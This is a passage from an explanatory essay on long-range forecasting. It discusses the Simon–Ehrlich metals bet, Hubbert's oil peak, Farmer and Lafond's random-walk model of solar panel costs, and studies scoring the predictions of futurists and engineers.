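Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, partly because resources and pollution are the hardest quantities to measure. They add that the model's relationships hold only until decline begins, since people would then reorganize their economies. Bardi (2025) is less cautious. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, he repeats his usual view that models are not predictions, but takes this one as a sign that collapse is imminent. The world economy is still growing. If it continues to grow until 2031,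 that will be evidence against the refitted dates, but hardly against the general claim that growth must stop by 2100.

### The bet on five metals

Economists objected to World3 mainly because it gave prices too small a role. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people have a reason to find more, use less or switch to something else. Julian Simon, an economist who believed this would keep happening, challenged Ehrlich to a bet in 1980.

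Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the increase, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay the decrease. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, Ehrlich would have owed ten times as much if Simon had kept to his original offer of a $10,000 bet.

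Simon was right about that decade, but it was a lucky one to choose. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year interval from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 intervals. He would also have won 59.5 percent of the 25-year intervals. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately in each decade and found a nearly even split.

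The bet's design probably explains part of this difference. If one metal's price halves and another's doubles, Ehrlich loses $100 on the first and gains $200 on the second. He can therefore win on the basket even when prices show no overall trend. The 99 intervals also overlap heavily and contain fewer than eleven separate decades, so they provide much less evidence than 99 independent intervals would.

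Over the whole period, the prices of the five metals changed little, even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. This supports Simon's general view better than the bet did, because a ten-year price change depends on many things besides scarcity. Copper became cheaper in the 1980s partly because of a new way of extracting it, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, but the price of tin fell sharply when an international cartel collapsed in 1985.

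Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet to Simon, on measures that included global temperature. Simon declined. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes him as preferring "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions," and adds that food supply per person rose over the period in question. The planet also got warmer, so each side could have won on the measures it preferred.

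### Hubbert's peak

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the most successful forecast of this kind. In 1956 he argued that oil production in a region rises, peaks and falls in a rough bell shape, and that the area under the curve must equal all the oil that companies will ever extract there. He later expressed the idea as an equation:

annual production = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Q is the oil extracted so far, U is the total that companies will ever extract, and r sets the speed of growth. Production grows almost exponentially at first, peaks when Q reaches half of U, and then declines.

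For the United States without Alaska, Hubbert calculated that production would peak in about 1965 if U was 150 billion barrels and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. As in the arithmetic for World3, a third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years. American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million.

Production began to rise again after companies learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, which released oil that earlier drillers could not extract profitably. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. U depends on what drillers know how to do as well as on American rocks, but Hubbert had treated it as a fact about the rocks alone.

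Hubbert's forecast was still good for more than thirty years. Someone planning American energy supplies in 1970 would have done far better to trust it than to expect an unspecified invention. Such an invention did come, but too late to help the drivers who waited in line for gasoline in 1973 and 1979.

### Knowledge that comes too late

Malthus's forecast, and eventually Hubbert's, failed because people gained new knowledge, but nothing guaranteed that such knowledge would come before a shortage. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. British policy made the famine much worse, but farmers also had no treatment for the disease. In 1885, a French botanist published an effective treatment, a spray of copper sulfate and lime.

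The MIT team's point about delays still matters. Someone born today will not have children for at least about fifteen years, and some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill. By the time a shortage is obvious, people may have too little time left to solve it. Rising prices encourage people to look for a solution but don't guarantee that one exists.

Simon's optimism has the same weakness as Ehrlich's pessimism. He offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. By Deutsch's definition that is also a prophecy, though it has a better record. Some optimists have done badly, including one quoted in the Club of Rome report who thought humanity could end hunger within a decade or two. More than 600 million people were still going hungry in 2024.

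The chemist William Crookes handled the problem better in 1898. He warned that the world would run short of wheat within about thirty years unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. He could not say how they would do it, or whether they would. Fritz Haber demonstrated a workable process in 1909, and a German factory was using it by 1913.

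## Forecasting the price of solar panels and 52 other technologies

Malthus in effect assumed that farming methods would never improve, and the World3 team let most improvements happen once and then stop. Both needed an estimate of how fast technology would progress, and neither had a good way to make one. The simplest way is a rate forecast, which assumes that a technology will keep improving at its past rate. It is harder to find out how far to trust the forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tried to do so by testing the method on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and solar panels.

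### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. He forecast that it would keep doing so for ten years, from about 60 to about 65,000, and this turned out to be close. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. People now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

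cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by just under 10 percent a year and halves about every seven years.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a different rule in 1936. The cost of building an airplane fell by about 20 percent every time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is:

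cost = cost of the first unit × (total units ever made)^ω

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that ω is −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of total production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast if production grows steadily. The total number of solar panels ever made grew by about 37 percent a year, or 0.318 on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the Wright's law exponent, −0.38, gives a yearly price change of −0.121 on the same scale, which matches the rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Both laws are trends in Popper's sense.

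### A random walk with drift

Costs don't fall smoothly, so a forecaster has to decide what a bad year means. Suppose that solar panels usually get 10 percent cheaper each year, but a shortage of silicon holds the price steady this year. Someone who fits a line to the whole record will expect the price to drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that the lost year is lost for good, and that next year's 10 percent will come off whatever the price is now. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift:

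yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. The drift μ is the average step, and nₜ is that year's noise, a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. For solar panels K is about 0.15, so the change in a typical year differs from the average by about 15 percent.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ average steps. The true drift is unknown, so the forecaster estimates it from the last m yearly changes. The forecast can then be wrong for two reasons:

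- **Future noise.** Each coming year brings a new shock with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years contribute K²τ.
- **A wrong drift.** The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m.

The noise in the past is independent of the noise in the future, so the two contributions add:

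error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The next table uses solar's K of 0.15. A typical error of "× 1.7" means that a true cost 1.7 times higher or lower than the forecast is one standard deviation away from it.

| Years ahead (τ) | τ²/m with 5 past changes | τ²/m with 33 past changes | Typical error, 5 changes | Typical error, 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 | × 1.4 |
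| 10 | 20 | 3.0 | × 2.3 | × 1.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 12.1 | × 4.5 | × 2.3 |

A longer price record greatly improves a forecast 20 years ahead but barely improves one for next year. Error in the estimated drift becomes the larger source of forecast error once the forecast covers more years than the record.

American solar prices show that forecasts based on a short record can be badly wrong. The US Energy Information Administration's table *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22* puts the price of a watt of solar capacity at $3.49 in 2008 and $0.75 in 2013. Extending that five-year trend would have given a forecast of about 5 cents for 2022. The actual price was 39 cents, or about 31 cents in 2013 dollars. Extending the long-run fall of 10 percent a year from 2013 would have given 30 cents in 2013 dollars. A match that close was lucky, since the typical error nine years ahead is a factor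 of about 1.7.

### Six thousand hindcasts

The technologies improved at very different speeds, and the ones that improved fastest also improved most erratically. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this link.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change per year | Noise (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
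| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (United States) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |

To test the formula, they went back to each year in each record and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast costs in every later year they had data for, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

Missing next year's cost by 10 percent would be a huge error for milk and a small one for memory chips. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the size the formula predicts for that technology and number of years. If the formula is right, all the rescaled errors should follow one bell-shaped distribution, whether they come from two-year forecasts for milk or fifteen-year forecasts for transistors. That distribution should be Student's t, which has more large errors than the normal distribution, because the forecaster has to estimate K as well as the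 drift. With only five past changes, having to estimate K doubles the expected square of the rescaled error.

The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by adding to each year's new shock, vₜ, a share θ of the previous year's:

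nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

They found that θ = 0.63 worked well. With this value, a 10 percent shock this year eventually moves the cost by about 16 percent, and the error variance of a long-range forecast rises by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9. Some of the autocorrelation may arise only because averaging prices over a calendar year spreads a sudden change across two years. With the correction, the errors from different technologies and time spans fall on one curve.

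The result is impressive, with some qualifications. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so that part of the test is not a real hindcast. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology gives only about 0.25, which fits worse. Still, no single value was guaranteed to match the errors at 20 different time spans. The 6,391 hindcasts also overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

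### Solar panels from 2013 to 2030

In 1956, a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Farmer and Lafond used the 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to forecast the price in 2030.

The average step was −0.10, so 17 steps make −1.7. Since e^(−1.7) is 0.18, the middle forecast is 0.18 × $0.82, or 15 cents. Before correcting for runs of good and bad years, the variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). The part in parentheses is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8, and multiplying by K² gives 0.58. The correction raises the variance to 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03. There is about a 5 percent chance that the price won't fall, because the forecast would have to be too low by at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations.

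The same calculation gives a forecast for 2026, also in 2013 dollars:

| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast | $0.22 | $0.15 |
| 68 percent range | $0.09 to $0.53 | $0.05 to $0.42 |
| 95 percent range | $0.04 to $1.21 | $0.02 to $1.13 |
| Chance of no fall since 2013 | 7% | 5% |

Without the correction, the 5 percent chance would be about 1 percent, and with the lower θ of 0.25 it would be about 3 percent. The solar record alone shows almost no runs of good and bad years, so Farmer and Lafond got the more cautious figure by using data from other technologies. That seems sensible, because 33 years of data can hardly establish the frequency of events that happen about once a century.

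In mid-November 2026, Chinese manufacturers were selling standard panels for export at $0.106 a watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). That is about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, roughly a third of the middle forecast. The model gave a price that low about a 10 percent chance. But American buyers, who face high import tariffs, were paying about $0.28 a watt early in the year, according to pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026). That is 20 cents in 2013 dollars, very close to the middle forecast. Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices, so neither figure is an exact comparison. Both are well inside the 95 percent range, but that range is easy to hit because it runs from 4 cents to $1.21.

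The Chinese price may also be lower than the technology alone would justify. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, write that Chinese companies have too many factories and are selling panels for close to what they cost to make, or less. Prices were still close to most companies' cash costs in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026). If some of these companies close, the price could rise even if the technology gets no worse.

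Over short periods, news about the market can matter more than the trend. In January 2026 the export price rose by almost 13 percent in one week, because solar cells had become more expensive and China was about to end a tax rebate on exports. One large manufacturer said the price of silver, which is used in the cells, would also keep panels from getting much cheaper, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reports that in October, buyers could order panels for delivery in late 2027 at $0.105 a watt, practically the current price. The long-run trend suggests a fall of about 10 percent a year after inflation. For a one-year forecast, the traders' price is probably the better guide, because traders know about the silver price and the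 tax change.

### Whether production makes things cheaper

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law in the same way on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave it a considerable advantage by using the amounts that companies later produced, which no real forecaster would have known. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

They explain this by noting that one unusual year hardly changes the total ever produced, so the total grows smoothly even when yearly production doesn't. The total therefore rises almost steadily with time, and we cannot tell from the data whether costs fall because of experience or merely as time passes.

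The difference matters to governments. If experience makes panels cheaper, subsidizing solar power now will lower its cost later. If costs fall for other reasons, such as university research, a government could save its money and wait. Falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established which explanation is correct.

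Milk is a reason to be careful about attributing falling costs to production experience. Its cost fell by about 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only about 0.7 percent a year, so Wright's law implies that the cost drops by 83 percent each time cumulative production doubles, which takes about a century at that pace. It is hard to believe that farmers learned so much just from producing more milk, when they could also buy better feed, machines and medicines that other industries had developed.

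The world had about 140 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2013, and Dardour and colleagues put the total at the end of 2025 at 2,393 gigawatts. That is just over four doublings, which by Wright's law should have cut the price from 82 cents to about 28 cents in 2013 dollars. Moore's law gives about 25 cents for the same date, so knowing how much solar power people would build would not have improved the forecast.

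Both methods did much better than most official and academic forecasts. Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues, in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large economic models that researchers use to study climate policy. On average, the modelers expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none expected as much as 6 percent. It fell by about 15 percent a year. Dardour and colleagues report a similar drop for large solar plants, from $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 to $1,069 in 2020. The modelers had far more information about energy than a trend line contains, but many built in a minimum price they thought solar power would never go below. No law of nature supported these minimums, although they resembled limit forecasts.

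Extending trends worked less well for the amount of solar power. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels provide 16 percent of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar provided about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation will be far too high, and the agency's figure will probably be much too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that they had no reliable error estimate for production.

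### Technologies missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. They made this choice using the complete records, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. The 13 included gasoline, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear power.

Nuclear power began commercially in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells. According to Farmer and Lafond, its electricity became two or three times more expensive over the following decades, and for much of that time American experts underestimated its future cost by about a factor of three. This does not refute the random-walk method, because someone who applied it after several years of increases would have forecast more increases. But it does mean the hindcasts cannot show how often promising technologies disappoint.

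Selection also happened before Farmer and Lafond received the data. Most of the records come from published studies of experience curves, and people tend to write such studies about products that got cheaper. A product that a company abandons after three years also leaves no 30-year price record. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong bias in their sample, and suspect that the same bias explains why early researchers repeatedly found that costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling.

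The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and most of these records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The price of oil, the raw material for many of the chemicals, roughly quadrupled over the next two years. The hindcasts therefore leave out the kind of shock that would have tested them most severely. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the sample and got similar results, but this check would not reveal a gap that affects nearly all the chemicals.

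The sample is full of technologies with long records of improvement, so it is a fair comparison for solar panels, which by 2013 had been getting cheaper for more than half a century. But someone who used the same error formula for a product with only five years of improvement would be much too confident.

Even a long trend must eventually end. If the price of solar panels kept falling by 10 percent a year from its 2013 level, it would reach 2 cents a watt in 2050. A square metre of panel produces about 240 watts in full sunlight, so the glass, frame, cells and labor for that square metre would have to cost less than $5 in total. More efficient cells cannot help much unless manufacturers add other materials to the silicon. The best panels on the market turn nearly 25 percent of sunlight into electricity, and physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to about 29 percent. The random-walk formula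 does not include such limits, so a forecaster has to add them separately.

The price of panels is also a shrinking part of the price of solar electricity. Panels and inverters, the devices that convert the panels' current for the grid, made up on average about 35 percent of the cost of a solar plant in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues. The rest included cables, land preparation, wages and permits. New solar plants were 6 percent cheaper to build in 2025 than in 2024, but their electricity cost about the same, partly because borrowing had become more expensive in China. The agency's modelers expect the cost of building plants to fall by roughly 10 percent a year until 2030 and 3 percent a year after that. Like the World3 team, they describe their results as indicative rather than predictive.

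### A steady rate from unpredictable inventions

Farmer and Lafond could forecast that solar panels would get cheaper without knowing which new designs would be invented, though they admit that forecasting innovation might seem to be an oxymoron. In 2025, 88 percent of the panels on the market used a design called TOPCon, in which an extremely thin layer of oxide reduces the energy lost where metal touches the silicon. German researchers introduced it in about 2013, the year the solar forecast starts. Farmer and Lafond could not have learned about it from past prices.

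As with the buttons and thread, we can sometimes predict the whole without predicting its parts. Suppose that engineers try 100 small ideas a year for making panels cheaper. Each idea has a 10 percent chance of working, whatever happens to the others, and each one that works cuts the cost by about 1 percent. On average, ten ideas will work and the cost will fall by about 10 percent. The standard deviation of the number of successes is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3, so in most years the cost will fall by 7 to 13 percent, even though nobody can say in advance which ideas will work.

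Now suppose that all the progress depends on one big idea a year, which also has a 10 percent chance of working but cuts the cost by 63 percent if it does. On the logarithmic scale, average progress is the same as before, but the standard deviation is ten times as large. The cost doesn't change in nine years out of ten, so a forecaster would need a very long record to measure the average.

This may help explain why solar power has been easier to forecast than nuclear power. Manufacturers make panels by the million and can change one step of the process at a time. A nuclear plant is huge and takes years to build, so engineers get few chances to try something and learn from it.

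The explanation works only to the extent that the improvements succeed or fail independently. The noise in solar prices is about 15 percent a year, five times the noise in the example with 100 ideas. Much of it must therefore come from events that affect every manufacturer at once, such as silicon shortages, tariffs and price wars. The explanation also requires a steady supply of ideas, and maintaining that supply for computer chips took more and more researchers.

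The method also requires a record of past prices. No power station has ever sold electricity from nuclear fusion, so there are no yearly price changes from which to estimate a drift.

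## How the long-range predictions of futurists and engineers turned out

An invention that doesn't exist yet has no price trend to extend, so forecasts of new inventions have mostly relied on judgment. Since the 1960s, futurists, engineers and novelists have published long lists of what would exist by 2000 or 2020, and other people have since counted how many of the predictions came true. Their counts range from 3 percent to more than 75 percent, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

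### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet." About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

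The panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defense, and mining with nuclear explosives. The pass mark was strict enough that an item could fail even when most of the panel thought it had happened. For example, if five judges gave an item a 2 and three gave it a 3, it failed with an average of 2.4.

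About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow. The economist John Kay, writing about the same book, says that change was slower than they expected nearly everywhere except in electronics, where it was faster. Both can be right, because this kind of scoring favors fields that move faster than expected. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 counts as a success even if it arrives in 1980.

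Luke Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each innovation on their first list very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. They described a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 mean probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so everything on the first list should have had a better than 83 percent chance. Kahn and Wiener do say that they aren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations seems to do that.

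### Fourteen percent and seventy-six percent

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested forecasts that named a year for a particular event. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its target year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2004 and 2016. About 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer ones did, even though they had wider windows. They also found that events were as likely to come early as late, so adding a few years to every date would not have fixed the problem.

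Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for the year 2020, from five publications of the 1990s, including a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, giving partial credit where a technology did some of what the forecaster had expected. The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did best. Those about sensors, networks and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor.

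Kott and Perconti used a more generous rule than Fye and colleagues. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment, in any technologically developed country. By that rule, one of the worst forecasts in *The Year 2000*, about civilian uses of nuclear explosives, would have been a success. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires, starting before Kahn and Wiener's book came out.

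Some of the 81 forecasts were also easy. Forecasters predicted that drones would serve as scouts, which they did in the Gulf War of 1991, and that soldiers would widely use computers on the battlefield. Other forecasts contradicted each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected none on the ground or in the air. At least one of them had to be wrong, so the collection could not have scored 100 percent.

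### Novelists and futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported on a test of three science-fiction writers. He was then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, and wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three." A consultancy, Arb Research, searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored every prediction it could find. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

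| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring the third group | Share right, counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. On the hardest ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine," meaning about what you would expect from thoughtful people making little effort.

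The software engineer Dan Luu (2022) scored predictions by a different group, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found them much less accurate. The business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10 percent of his predictions right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, got 7 percent. Michio Kaku, the physicist who lost the bet with Horgan about a unified theory, got 3 percent.

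Luu scored Kurzweil on a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86 percent of the time. Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59. Two people can hardly differ that much over facts, so they must have been using different standards. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if it came true as written and on time. Kurzweil had said, for example, that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s. They do now, so a generous judge might say he was right about the technology but set the date too early. Luu's method scores a translating telephone that arrived many years late the same as human hibernation, which hasn't arrived at all. That is the correct way to score dates, but it makes Kurzweil's general picture of the future look worse than it was.

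Luu also thinks Arb's scoring was too lenient. Arb gave full marks for a passage in which Asimov only asks a series of questions about computers in sports, and for a prediction that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. But vague wording can also hurt a forecaster. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Sputnik went up eight years later, but Arb marked him wrong because the context was ordinary elderly people retiring to the Moon.

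Forecasters tend to score well when they grade their own predictions. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 percent. He compares rereading Albright's paper to having cold water splashed in his face.

The results depend as much on which forecasters are chosen as on who judges them. After the futurists did so badly, Luu looked for people with better records and chose a few from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in detail, while bad ones apply one big idea to everything. This is plausible, but Luu admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. A fair test would choose the experts before anyone knew how their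 predictions had turned out.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | 33 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | 45% |
| Technology forecasts with a date | 11 or more | Event close to the stated year | 14% |
| Military technology of the 1990s | 20 to 30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
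| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 or more | Clearly right, with ambiguous cases left out | 32% to 47% |
| Kurzweil | Various | True as written and on time | 7% |

### Missing probabilities and missing comparisons

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed the older studies in this table and found it hard to learn much from them. One problem was vague wording. Another was that few of the forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can work out whether they were calibrated.

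The forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was good. But the population was growing by about 1.8 percent a year in the mid-1970s, and extending that rate would have given 6.4 billion. The work behind the forecast therefore added almost nothing to its accuracy. For most inventions nobody can make even this comparison, because no one polled ordinary engineers in 1967 about what they expected.

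Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their predictions. Nobody assigned the methods at random, either, so when one method did better than another, the people who chose it may just have been better forecasters.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since published a long-range test that avoids several of these problems. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* revisits probabilities that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He had asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

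Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). Someone who knew how often changes in nuclear status would happen, and gave every country that probability, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, expertise made no difference (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the rest), and accuracy fell with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation.

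So people can make useful probability forecasts over 25 years, at least on some questions. But the evidence is thin, because there were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they answered quickly, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. The choice of subject also limits how far the result applies to technology. The United States had built nuclear weapons in 1945, so Pakistan and North Korea needed to acquire knowledge that already existed. Like the American engineer who might have forecast Japan's railways, the specialists were predicting the spread of knowledge rather than its growth.

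### The inventions nobody listed

All these studies score predictions people made, so they leave out the inventions nobody predicted, which are the ones that matter for Popper's argument.

In 1937, a US government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report on coming inventions. Its short list of the most important included television, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber, the mechanical cotton picker and fax machines. Most of the items on the list became common within a few decades, but it left out antibiotics, nuclear energy, the jet engine and the electronic computer.

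A made-up example shows how much the two kinds of success can differ. Two forecasters each publish a list of inventions they expect in the next thirty years. After thirty years, historians who have seen neither list choose the 50 inventions from that period that mattered most.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 100 | 200 |
| Predictions that came true | 70 | 80 |
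| Share that came true | 70% | 40% |
| Important inventions predicted | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Important inventions missed | 35 | 20 |

The first forecaster is right 70 percent of the time but missed 35 of the 50 important inventions. Most of the correct predictions were about things that made little difference. Leaving out the 30 failed predictions would have raised the score to 100 percent without adding any of the missed inventions. The second forecaster looks much worse in an audit, but an army that fears surprise might prefer the second list if it could afford to investigate 120 ideas that lead nowhere.

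Computer scientists call the first measure precision and the second recall. Nobody has measured recall for any of the lists above, partly because people would disagree about which inventions belong among the 50 and whether the smartphone is one invention or a dozen. Kott and Perconti write that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, and they recommend studying such failures. They still conclude that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable." Their results support this for the technologies on their list, all of which people could already describe in the 1990s.

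A forecaster can also predict the right invention but miss its importance. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko points out that the success of wireless telephones surprised even some of the people who invented and promoted them. A correct prediction that mobile phones would exist would have given a telephone company little idea of how successful they would be.

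Forecasters in the 1960s foresaw a good deal of computing, so recall isn't hopeless in every field. But nobody could have predicted nuclear fission in 1900, and leaving it off a list of predictions would not lower the list's score in an audit. A high score on the listed predictions is therefore no evidence against Popper or Deutsch, though it is evidence against the broader idea that nobody can say anything useful about technology thirty years ahead.

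### Forecasts that something cannot be done

People also make the opposite mistake of declaring that an invention will never come. The best-known case is Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933, he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine."

Rutherford had a good reason. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced. Protons and nuclei repel each other because both have a positive charge, and Rutherford could foresee no improvement that would change that.

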